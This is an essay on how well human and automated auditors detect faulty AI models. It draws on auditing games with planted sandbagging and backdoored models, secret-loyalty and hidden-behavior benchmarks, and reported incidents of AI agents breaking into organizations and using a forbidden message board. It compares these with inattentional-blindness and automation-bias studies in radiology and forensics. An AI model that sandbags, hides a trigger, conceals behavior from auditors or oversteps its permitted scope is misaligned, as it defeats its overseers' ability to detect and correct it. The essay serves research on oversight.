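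The blue team also had good evidence against Cedar and didn't use it. Its probes, simple classifiers trained to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, gave raised readings for Cedar on many tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the team had trouble validating them. It preferred to rely on transcripts and prompts, where Cedar looked fine because the red team had trained it to imitate a real weaker model.

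The best method in the game was to train each model on a single correct solution to a test question and see how much its score rose. This restored Cedar's performance and persuaded the team that Cedar was sandbagging. It would probably have exposed Oak as well, but the team ran out of time. The training also raised Baobab's score on the science test by ten points, so the team kept accusing Baobab.

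A trial game is evidence that suspicion alone did not cause the false accusations. The trial used simpler models and had a limit of 40 person-hours. The blue team expected planted sandbaggers then too, but it accused none of its three sound models. The main difference was that those sound models had no misleading habits. Suspicion seems to produce false alarms when a sound model also behaves in misleading ways, and real models have many harmless oddities. The team also learned after the trial that it had missed a sandbagger, which could have made it more willing to accuse models.

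### Whether there is a fault, and which one

Taylor and Bloom distinguish two auditing tasks. In the game of Marks and colleagues, the teams had to pick the right hypothesis from a huge number of possibilities. In the sandbagging game, the hypothesis was fixed and the blue team had to weigh the evidence for and against it. False alarms are a much greater danger in the second task, because an auditor can accept the hypothesis without having to explain anything.

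In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a small model to write insecure code whenever its prompt implied that it was working among other AI agents, and secure code otherwise. They then gave an AI auditor 36 unlabeled samples of the model's work and asked whether the model followed a hidden policy and, if so, what triggered it. They ran this audit ten times on the faulty model and ten times on a clean one.

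| Question | Faulty model | Clean model | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a hidden policy? | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Did the auditor name the real trigger? | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

The last two columns are calculated from the counts, with half a case added to each cell because rates of 0% and 100% would make d′ infinite. These estimates are very rough because there was only one model of each kind. When asked whether a policy existed, the auditor said yes in almost every case, but the samples contained enough information to identify the real one.

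The second result is less reassuring outside a game. Wang and Mannby could discard the wrong answers about the clean model because they knew the real trigger. An auditor who doesn't know it may confidently describe a trigger that a clean model doesn't have. The auditor can test the description by giving the model the same tasks with and without the supposed trigger and counting the insecure answers. Wang and Mannby recommend matched comparisons of this kind. Their case was easy because the faulty model wrote insecure code nearly every time the trigger was present and never when it was absent.

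### Hints of increasing detail

A specific suspicion might tell auditors where to look, even if general suspicion makes them say yes too readily. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, varied how much an auditor knew about models with a secret loyalty. In certain circumstances, these models would encourage a user to take extreme action on behalf of one particular politician. The auditors used five fixed techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer, and tried each technique 30 times on each model. The table shows the best result any technique achieved on any of the main trained models, after a person checked each apparent success.

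| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus the circumstances that set off this one | 0% |
| The same, plus the politician but not the circumstances | 17% |

Knowing the kind of fault or when it would appear did not help. Only knowing the politician's name helped, and even then the best technique failed five times out of six.

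Lamerton and Roger also gave an auditor both the name and the circumstances, and let Petri run 20 conversations with each model. The loyal behavior appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main trained models, but also in 70% of those with the smallest model before any such training. An auditor who knows exactly what to look for can steer a conversation so firmly that even a model without the fault shows the behavior, and the result then reflects the auditor's script more than the model.

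Repeating an audit with a false hint can show how much of a finding comes from the hint itself. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed audit of one trained model with four other politicians in place of the real one. With the fixed techniques, the model showed loyalty to the real politician in 18% of attempts and to each of the others in 4% to 8%. The rates for the wrong names are an estimate of what a detailed hint produces by itself, at least in this model, so only the excess over them is evidence of the planted loyalty. Organizers of log reviews could use the same control by naming a fault they know is absent and counting how many reviewers report it.

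Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) used a different design in *Who's the Evil Twin?*. They gave a blue team pairs of models, one sound and one faulty, and asked which was which. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the study in 2026 as *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*. Since every pair contains exactly one faulty model, auditors gain nothing by accusing models on weaker evidence. If a hint improves their results, it must have improved their ability to tell the models apart.

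In the first round, the models classified images, and the faulty ones labeled any image with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The most successful method made tiny changes to images, designed to cause mistakes, and compared how badly each model did. It picked the faulty model 82% of the time without a hint. Giving the team color statistics from the training images did not improve on that. When told that trucks were overrepresented in the faulty model's training data, the team reached 100% by testing only images of trucks, though it still had not found the red triangle. Another method, adding random noise to images, was near chance both without the truck hint (58%) and with it (54%).

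Hints mattered more for the language models, though not in every round. The blue team extracted a hidden set of instructions from one model's prompt without a hint. In another round, the red team had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter from a model. Standard tests showed nothing, and the blue team discovered the gap only after a very strong hint, by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to book titles. In a round on false medical claims, the red team suggested asking for stories about a person with cancer. The blue team noticed that the faulty model's stories tended to end happily, but still failed to work out that the model had learned to promise cures for incurable diseases. These were single rounds with small models, and the red team gave different kinds of hints in each, so we can't tell from them how much hints help in general.

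### Leads for automated auditors

Automated auditors allow many more repetitions. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that one such agent had found seven of ten behaviors planted in test models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison since then, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model, then submits ten guesses, and succeeds if any is right.

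One experiment comes close to comparing open and directed review. Some agents had only the ordinary means of talking to the model, while others could also read summaries of 50 earlier Petri conversations with it, selected because they looked concerning or bizarre. These leads lowered the overall success rate slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%, but they had large and opposite effects for two kinds of model. Agents with the leads identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 without them. They identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without them.

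The agents' behavior explains much of the loss. Those that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as the others did. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which agents without the summaries almost never considered. Petri's standard seeds concentrate on high-stakes sabotage, so most of the leads in the summaries concerned faults that these models didn't have. One would expect this pattern if suspicion directs attention.

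The most useful tools in the benchmark automatically generated many different prompts, ran them all and returned the answers, without giving the agents a lead. The best of these tools raised the success rate to 58%. The gain was largest for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and were then trained to conceal the behavior with the more effective of two methods. Every model in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would report one where none exists.

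Leads also affect the evidence itself. A person reading old logs can't change what is in them, but an auditor like Petri creates the situations in which it observes a model. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave such auditors extra material and measured, on a scale from 1 to 10, how badly the audited models then behaved. The clearest results were for reward hacking, which here means cheating on a coding task that the model can't solve honestly.

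Slater and colleagues first gave the auditors transcripts of the model's earlier performance on a benchmark for reward hacking. Reward-hacking scores rose in all four combinations of auditor and audited model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditors only the benchmark's abstract, which described the test but not the model's behavior, produced most of the same increase, so the auditors had mainly learned how to build a situation that encourages cheating rather than where this particular model was weak.

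Giving auditors a real code base to make their scenarios more realistic had the opposite effect. Reward-hacking scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, and were already at the bottom of the scale in the remaining two. Neither the code base nor the transcripts had a consistent effect on scores for sycophancy or for obeying harmful instructions. With a different description of reward hacking, the code base still lowered the scores in three of four combinations, but the transcripts no longer raised them.

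A score of 6.1 therefore means that the auditor found a situation in which the model cheats, not that the model is worse than a score of 1.7 suggested. This is useful for discovering what a model might do, but misleading when a company compares two models, or one model before and after a change, and the auditors had different briefings.

### When hardly any model is faulty

Every model was faulty in both *AuditBench* and the game run by Marks and colleagues. The share of faulty models was 60% in Anthropic's saboteur game, 50% in the pairs and 40% in the sandbagging game. Nobody expects shares anywhere near this high among real models awaiting release, let alone among ordinary logs.

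What an auditor should conclude from the same evidence depends on how common saboteurs are. An auditor who knows that three of five models are saboteurs should start at 60%. Reaching 97% from there takes evidence that multiplies the odds of sabotage by about 22. If only one model in 1,000 were a saboteur, the same evidence would raise the auditor's credence to about 2%. The evidence in Anthropic's game was probably much stronger than that, since the researcher gave 97% only as a lower bound and some transcripts contained open declarations of sabotage. But an auditor could reasonably dismiss a subtler case in an ordinary audit even if it would be convincing in a game.

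The games also provide little evidence of how often auditors would accuse sound models in practice. The sandbagging game, its trial and the saboteur game had eight sound models between them. Even if the auditors had cleared all eight, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. A company that audits many models needs to know whether the rate is 10% or 1%, and would need to audit hundreds of sound models to find out.

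Auditors' effort is likely to change as well. A blue team that finds nothing on the first day assumes it hasn't looked hard enough. An auditor who has cleared the last 50 models is more likely to assume there is nothing to find, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A better test would hide a sabotaging model in a long series of routine audits without telling the auditors when, or whether, to expect one.

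Since the saboteur game, Anthropic has missed a serious fault in audits of its real models. In September 2026, referring to its models' break-ins at real organizations, the company admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". METR (2026) had already questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, in a review of the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had noticed some minor misbehavior that the assessment missed, and thought there might be more.

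The models in the saboteur game had the goal of harming Anthropic, whereas the models in the break-ins were trying to complete the exercises they had been given. More importantly, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. When it later built a simulation of that kind, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. A simulation is not the real internet, and Anthropic had designed this one after the fact to resemble the incident. But an auditor does not need to be especially attentive to notice behavior that frequent, so the earlier audits most likely missed it because none of their tests put the model in that situation.

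## Gorillas hidden in a dataset and in lung scans

Most people open a record for some purpose other than finding a hidden fault. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested what people can miss when they have another task. They made up a dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day, and gave it to students from a statistics course in Düsseldorf. One group had to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that they were positively correlated in men. These students also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data.

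Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a picture of a waving gorilla. Nine of the 14 students without hypotheses found it (64%), compared with five of the 19 who had hypotheses (26%), according to *Gorillas in the midst of data* (2021), a blog post about the paper. The gorilla is a reference to a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, in which people watched a film of a basketball game and counted one team's passes. About half of them did not notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked into the game and pounded their chest. The film became the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness.

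Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to discover the gorilla, but that figure is an odds ratio (4.8). The proportion who found it was about 2.4 times as high as among students with a hypothesis. The published P value of 0.034 matches a one-sided Fisher's exact test, and a two-sided test on the same counts gives 0.040. If one of the nine students who found the gorilla without a hypothesis had missed it, the one-sided value would have been about 0.08.

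The hypotheses seem to have made students miss the gorilla mainly by leading them not to plot the data. Students could test all three hypotheses without a plot, and Yanai and Lercher found that those who had hypotheses very often didn't draw one. Unlike the people watching the film, these students never had the gorilla in view. Similarly, a log reviewer might search the transcripts for a network address and read only the matches. Although the students were invited to add other conclusions, 14 of the 19 still missed the gorilla.

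Some of the difference may have other causes. The students with hypotheses had more work to do and perhaps less time to explore. The instructions, reproduced in the blog post *Your AI can’t see gorillas* (2025), also told the open group to "Examine the data appropriately!" and the other group to think about which statistical test to use. The first instruction is practically a request for a plot. Students with hypotheses were also about twice as likely to give up early or never start, although this could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21, with 44 students). No group received data without a hidden picture, so we can't tell how many patterns the open group would have reported in pure noise.

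### Whether anyone can look without a hypothesis

*The data-hypothesis relationship* (Felin, Koenderink and colleagues, 2021), a sharp reply to the paper, argues that nobody can observe anything without some hypothesis. Yanai and Lercher had defended exploratory "fishing expeditions", and Felin and colleagues answer that anyone who chooses a net has already guessed what is in the water. They also object that the gorilla has little to do with health data, and that the experimenters distracted the students much as a magician distracts an audience.

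Felin and two of the same co-authors had already criticized the basketball film in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*. They argue that the experimenters could just as well have asked about the two large letters "S" painted on the wall behind the players, or about the color of the floor, and each is obvious to a viewer looking for it. They add that a viewer looking for the gorilla would presumably get the number of passes wrong.

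In *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021), Yanai and Lercher reply that a hypothesis is an idea someone sets out to test. They call what a researcher already knows background, and had themselves written that exploration depends on it. They argue that if every expectation counted as a hypothesis, all conscious activity would involve hypotheses and the word would be useless. They had distracted the students deliberately, to find out whether hypotheses distract. The gorilla was only there to show whether a student had plotted the data, which is a sensible first step with any dataset.

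The two sides also disagree about a real discovery. In the late 1970s, physiologists recording electrical currents in the heart found one that behaved so strangely that they called it the "funny" current. Yanai and Lercher point out that nobody had set out to test for anything like it. Felin's co-author Denis Noble later helped build the mathematical model of this current. In *Data bias* (2021), Felin and colleagues respond that the current was strange only in light of the model the team was using at the time, and that many other currents behave the same way without surprising anyone. They conclude that the alternative to a hypothesis that blinds researchers is a better hypothesis.

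Yanai and Lercher have the stronger case about their own experiment. They claimed that having a hypothesis to test can keep people from noticing other things, and they varied whether participants had one. But Felin and colleagues are right that an open review requires knowing what is normal. Claude's use of URL shorteners, for example, looks odd only to a reader who knows what its web-fetching tool normally allows. An instruction to report anything unusual is of little use to someone who has never read an ordinary transcript, so the best person for an open review is probably someone who has read a great many of them.

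### Language models and the same data

In February 2025, *Your AI can't see gorillas* gave the dataset to ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the open instructions. Both calculated averages, drew scatter plots and commented on the correlation, but neither mentioned a gorilla. When the blogger uploaded an image of the plot and asked ChatGPT to look again, it replied that the points had formed "an artistic pattern". Claude, shown the same image, noticed curves and gaps that real measurements would not produce and concluded that the data was artificial, which is arguably a more useful discovery for an analyst than the gorilla.

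The models may never have seen their own plots. A commenter in the discussion *Are LLMs able to notice the "gorilla in the data"?* argued that ChatGPT received only the code it had written unless a user uploaded the picture, and reported that ChatGPT easily identified the figure from a screenshot. If so, the models missed the gorilla for the same reason as the students who didn't plot the data. The trial can't show whether hypotheses make a model worse at noticing the gorilla, because the blogger left out the version of the task that included them. Both models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published the full comparison with current ones.

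The closest test on newer models concerns a different kind of expectation. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, asked models to plot data that contradicted common knowledge. In one altered version of a well-known dataset, more powerful cars used less fuel. In another example, larger diamonds cost less than smaller ones. According to Posit, a company that makes data-analysis software, none of the models described the diamond plot correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 reported "a strong positive relationship". Extra time to think and a private notepad hardly helped, though the models could read plots well when the columns had neutral names.

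Models have improved quickly on this test. Couch (2026), in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, reports that the best score on the altered datasets rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (released in March 2025) to 33% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and about 73% for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). By June 2026, models did well on invented data whose column names suggested the wrong answer, so most of the remaining errors involved altered versions of familiar datasets. Couch thinks a human data scientist would score close to 100% and expects models to do so soon.

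These expectations came from the models' training, and a briefing creates a different and probably weaker kind. Still, the early results suggest that an AI monitor could report the result it has learned to expect from a command, even when the transcript contains a different one. Developers can check for this by editing the output in an ordinary transcript and asking the monitor what happened.

### A gorilla and a tumor in the same kind of scan

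The students might have found the gorilla if they had drawn the plot. But Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe showed in *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013) that even experts can miss a gorilla in plain view. They asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule into the last case. Only four of the radiologists noticed it, and none of the novices who did the same task did, as *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* recounts. Eye tracking showed that most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

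So poor coverage can't explain the result. This matters to any company that relies on access records to prove that somebody reviewed a transcript, because those records show less than an eye tracker does. Of the 24 radiologists, 83% missed the gorilla, but with such a small sample, the true rate for such radiologists could be anywhere from about 63% to 95%. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of the field, cites a much larger trial with an even worse result, in which only 34 of 699 anesthesia staff reported a gorilla in a chest X-ray.

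Felin and colleagues' objection about relevance applies here too, because a radiologist has no medical reason to look for a gorilla. Lauren Williams and colleagues addressed the objection in *The invisible breast cancer* (2021) by using findings that matter to patients. Fifty radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and the last case also contained a 9.1-centimeter breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes. Williams and colleagues then asked another 30 radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph nodes.

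This fits a prediction by Felin and colleagues, who wrote that radiologists would presumably find the gorilla if asked to look for anything unusual. The effect is also far larger than in the student experiment, where the students with hypotheses were asked a similar open question. The difference may arise because the broad search was the task itself for Williams's second group, while the students reached the open question after three specific ones and could answer it with whatever they had already noticed.

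The figures count only misses, so they don't show how many harmless features the second group reported as abnormal in its broader search. Some radiologists in the first group may also have seen the lymph nodes but left them out because the task was about nodules, though this is less likely for a 9-centimeter mass.

Experience did not predict which of Williams's radiologists missed the findings, and other evidence on expertise is mixed. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* cites a study in which skilled basketball players noticed the gorilla in the film more often than novices did, but its subtitle states that expertise can increase inattentional blindness. An organization therefore can't assume that its most senior reviewers are immune to it.

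### An odd sentence in a written report

Transcripts are text, and the best evidence on text comes from *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe any abnormalities, grade them and suggest what to do next. In one report, the researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence between two sentences about the patient's bones. For 44 physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." For the other 46, it was a normal eye examination result, saying that the pupils reacted to light.

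Three-quarters of the first group marked or mentioned the *Doctor Who* line, but only 22% of the second group did the same for the eye examination. Both sentences were equally out of place, and neither took special knowledge to recognize, but the eye examination sounded like the rest of the report. Log reviewers usually face this harder case, because a forbidden command tends to have the same form as the permitted ones around it. A model writing in its reasoning that it is about to break a rule is more like the *Doctor Who* line.

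Of the 43 physicians who noticed the sentence, most did nothing about it. One mentioned wanting to contact the radiology department, and another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin next to a smiley face. More physicians might act at work, since a classroom exercise has no real department to call. But OpenAI's responders were at work in June 2026 when they found agents using a forbidden message board, and they let the run continue.

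The detection rates could be too low because Kates and colleagues never asked the physicians directly whether they had noticed anything strange. Some may have seen the sentence and not thought it worth writing down. The study also had no group assigned to find the sentence, although colleagues who helped with the pilot found it easily once they knew it was there.

### What people retain when they report nothing

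Nartker and colleagues' experiments suggest that part of what looks like blindness may be people's reluctance to report something they aren't sure they saw. They ran five experiments with about 25,000 people. In three, people judged which arm of a cross was longer while an extra line appeared for a fifth of a second. In the other two, they counted how often squares bounced off the edges of a display while a new shape took five seconds to cross it.

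As a group, people who denied noticing the extra line identified its color (d′ = 0.38) and side better than chance. Even 204 people who said they were highly confident they had noticed nothing unusual identified its side better than chance. Their sensitivity was low, however. In the last and largest experiment, d′ among those who had missed the moving shape was 0.12 for its color and 0.23 for its form, and they could not tell which side it had been on.

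Three of the experiments included trials without an extra object, so a criterion (c) can be calculated for them. The last column of the table gives the miss rate, calculated from d′ and c, that the same people would have had with a neutral criterion (c = 0), where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate.

| Unexpected object | Missed | False alarms | d′ | c | Misses, and false alarms, at c = 0 |
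|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 28% | 11% | 1.81 | 0.31 | 18% |
| Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57% | 6% | 1.33 | 0.85 | 25% |
| Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29% | 7% | 2.01 | 0.45 | 16% |

Under this model, caution accounts for between a third and a little over half of the misses. Removing it would raise false alarms to two to four times their rate in the experiments with moving shapes. Preventing the remaining misses would require better attention or a more visible object.

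A reviewer whose comments were published with the paper thinks the effect is smaller. In the first experiment, 107 people denied noticing the line, and 39 of them then picked the wrong side. If those 39 were guessing, about 39 others must have guessed correctly, which leaves 29 who knew the right side. Counting those 29 as having noticed lowers the rate of blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. In the other experiments, the same correction mostly lowers the rate by one to eight percentage points. Nartker and colleagues reply that this treats seeing as all or nothing, whereas they think people can see something faintly.

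The reviewer's calculation counts people who had kept enough information to answer a question about the object. The table shows what would happen if everybody said yes on weaker evidence, and some of the extra hits would be lucky guesses. In both calculations many people still miss the object, so the results don't support the idea that people in these experiments notice nearly everything but don't report it.

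The reviewer also doubts the result for highly confident people. Eighteen of the 204 were just as confident about which side the line had been on, which makes little sense if they had noticed nothing, and 14 of the 18 were right. The reviewer expects the other 186 to score at chance. But about 57% of them picked the correct side, by a rough calculation from the published d′, so the effect would be smaller and statistically fragile but still present. A more serious gap is that nobody in these experiments was asked to look for the extra object, so we don't know how many people would have missed it even with their full attention.

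Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may be cautious because they doubt what they saw, fear having to describe it, or worry that saying yes will make them look as if they neglected the task. An engineer who opens a transcript to find out why a run cost so much has the same reasons to stay quiet about a strange command. Asking the engineer which of two servers the model contacted avoids these worries, because the engineer can answer without accusing anybody.

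### From pictures to logs

That question works only for lines the engineer read. In a film or a scan, an unexpected object is in view while people attend to something else, so they may still pick up some of its features. This hardly happens with text. An engineer who scrolls past 200 lines of tool output has no faint impression of the address in line 150 and can only guess. Engineers who skip text are more like the students who never drew the plot, and the remedy is to have another person or an AI monitor read what they skipped.

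Reviewers of logs have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They can scroll back, search for a phrase and spend more than three minutes on a report. Many faults in logs, such as Claude Mythos 5's break-in, are much larger than a single odd sentence. But reviewers can notice some faults only by connecting two harmless-looking actions hundreds of steps apart. No gorilla experiment tests that, because anyone who attends to a gorilla recognizes it at once. The miss rates of 66% and 83% are therefore no basis for predicting how many faults log reviewers miss.

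The effect of the task's wording is more likely to carry over, since it was large among experts examining a finding in their own field. Organizers could easily adapt Williams's comparison by planting a serious fault in a transcript, then asking some reviewers to explain the cost of the run and others to report anything abnormal. Giving both groups transcripts without faults as well would provide the false-alarm rate that the radiology study lacks.

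Each person can take part in such a trial only once, because people who have found one planted fault will expect another. With discovery rates like those of the Düsseldorf students, the trial would need roughly 25 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and every new briefing would need new reviewers. AI monitors, however, can take the same test repeatedly.

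## Radiologists and fingerprint examiners told what to expect

Radiologists usually know why a doctor ordered the scan they are reading. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) reports that fingerprint examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time. Knowing the reason for a scan mostly improves radiologists' reports, but knowing about the case has contributed to serious mistakes in forensic work. Both groups are experts who compare small details in images, so the difference probably comes from the information they receive and what happens to their verdicts afterwards.

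### Clinical histories

Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 studies in which the same readers interpreted the same tests both with and without clinical information. Overall, readers were more accurate with the information, and no study found a significant loss of accuracy. In some studies, readers caught more disease without raising more false alarms. A newer review by Yapp and colleagues covers 22 studies. According to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, performance improved in 15, did not change significantly in six and got worse in one.

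A lower cutoff can't explain these results. Eleven of Loy and Irwig's studies compared areas under ROC curves, which plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff. A reader who only becomes more lenient moves along the same curve, so a larger area means better discrimination.

This is compatible with signal detection theory, in which a higher base rate moves the criterion but does not change d′. Unlike a base rate, which is the same for every record, a history differs from patient to patient. A history that mentions weight loss is evidence of cancer because weight loss is more common among people with cancer than among people without it.

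Clinical histories may improve radiologists' accuracy without helping them see anything new in the scans. In a study by Sarwar and colleagues, which *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* cites, the hit rate rose from 67% to 73% with clinical information and the false-alarm rate fell from 7% to 6%, an increase in d′ from about 1.9 to 2.2. If history and scan are independent sources of evidence, the square of the combined d′ is the sum of the two squares. A history with a d′ of about 1 would then account for the whole improvement. Such a history is fairly weak evidence, since using it alone with a neutral criterion would identify 69% of the sick and wrongly flag 31% of the healthy.

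*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* warns that simple comparisons can make clinical information look helpful even when it distorts the reading. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* illustrates this with three radiologists who read the scans of 84 patients. Their accuracy in detecting primary tumors rose from 77% to 87% when they had the clinical history. But 64 of the patients had known active cancer, so a reader who reported a tumor in every patient would have been right 76% of the time. If the histories mentioned the cancer, they would have made even a radiologist who barely looked at the images more accurate.

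The methods paper therefore proposes a different comparison. One group of radiologists reads the scans without the patients' histories, and someone then combines their findings with the histories. The other group has the histories while reading the scans. Both results then contain the same information, so any difference between them shows whether the history helped or harmed the reading itself. Some evidence suggests that histories direct attention. In two of the studies that Yapp and colleagues reviewed, readers with a history were better at locating abnormalities, although their overall performance did not improve.

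### Wrong suggestions from an AI system

A radiologist who sees an AI system's rating before reading a mammogram also starts with an expectation about the patient. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) tested what happens when that expectation is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

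The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results. They show how accurate the radiologists would be overall if they relied on the system to the same extent and it was wrong in 30% of cases, as in the second set, or in 2%.

| Experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall, AI wrong in 30% | Overall, AI wrong in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
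| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 79% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 80% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 82% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still got more than half of those cases wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean more false alarms. A radiologist who rates 70% of mammograms correctly without help would gain from a system that is wrong in 2% of cases, but only the most experienced would gain from one that is wrong in 30%.

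*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions served to build trust. The results also compare different mammograms. The radiologists read none of them without a suggestion, so we can't tell how well they would have done alone.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* fills this gap on a smaller scale. Nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked harmless features as aneurysms. For the scans with these false alerts, inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the annotations, but only seven with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have fully protected the last group, but each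 group had only three readers.

Readers may change a verdict because they looked again or because they deferred to someone else's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes residents who rated mammograms before and after seeing an AI system's output and gave a reason for each change. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the system had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the system. People don't always know why they changed their minds, but log reviewers could easily record their reasons whenever an AI monitor's verdict leads them to change their own.

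### The Swedish screening trial

Real AI systems can improve screening despite automation bias. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, or roughly 800 women in each. The signal detection measure d′ was about 3.0 with AI support and 2.8 without it.

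The trial's AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, while two read those with a score of 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that reading work fell by 44%. That is about 1.12 readings per mammogram instead of two, which suggests that around 12% got a second reading.

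Those 12% probably contained most of the cancers. In the study of software versions, the version used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87% of cancers that screening had detected. It also gave that score to 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing. The software's mistakes and the radiologists' mistakes therefore overlapped only in part, which is why combining them helped.

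The system's marks also showed radiologists where to look and left them to judge the spot themselves, whereas a suggested BI-RADS rating supplies the judgment. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from the second readings, because every woman in the AI group could get both. It also doesn't contradict Dratsch and colleagues. Some radiologists may have followed wrong scores or marks, but the trial measured the combined effect of right and wrong ones in the proportions a real system produces.

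The increase in the detection rate is hard to interpret, though. The rate is the share of all known cancers that were found at screening, where known cancers also include interval cancers. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which implies about 338 and 262 cancers found at screening. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had about 420 known cancers and the control group about 355, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Screening with AI therefore probably caught some cancers of a kind that remained undetected in the control group after two years. Some of these may be dangerous tumors found early, and others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

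Another way to use an AI system is to hide its results from the human readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI results. A high AI score sent the case to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement also did better than conventional double reading. It keeps the human readings independent of the AI but doesn't reduce the number of them.

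### How the FBI matched the wrong man

After terrorists attacked commuter trains in Madrid on March 11, 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a plastic bag. An FBI examiner searched a database of prints from more than 47 million people. One of the possible matches was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and on March 19 the FBI declared that the print was his. Agents arrested him on May 6, according to the US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). On May 19 the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was released the next day.

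Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints were similar, with as many as ten ridge features in roughly the same positions. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* describes how the examiner then also found similarities that did not exist. Before the search, the examiner had marked seven features of the print from the bag. After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner changed the type or position of five of them to fit it better, although four of those five had been right the first time. The examiner also charted five new features that had no counterpart on Daoud's finger.

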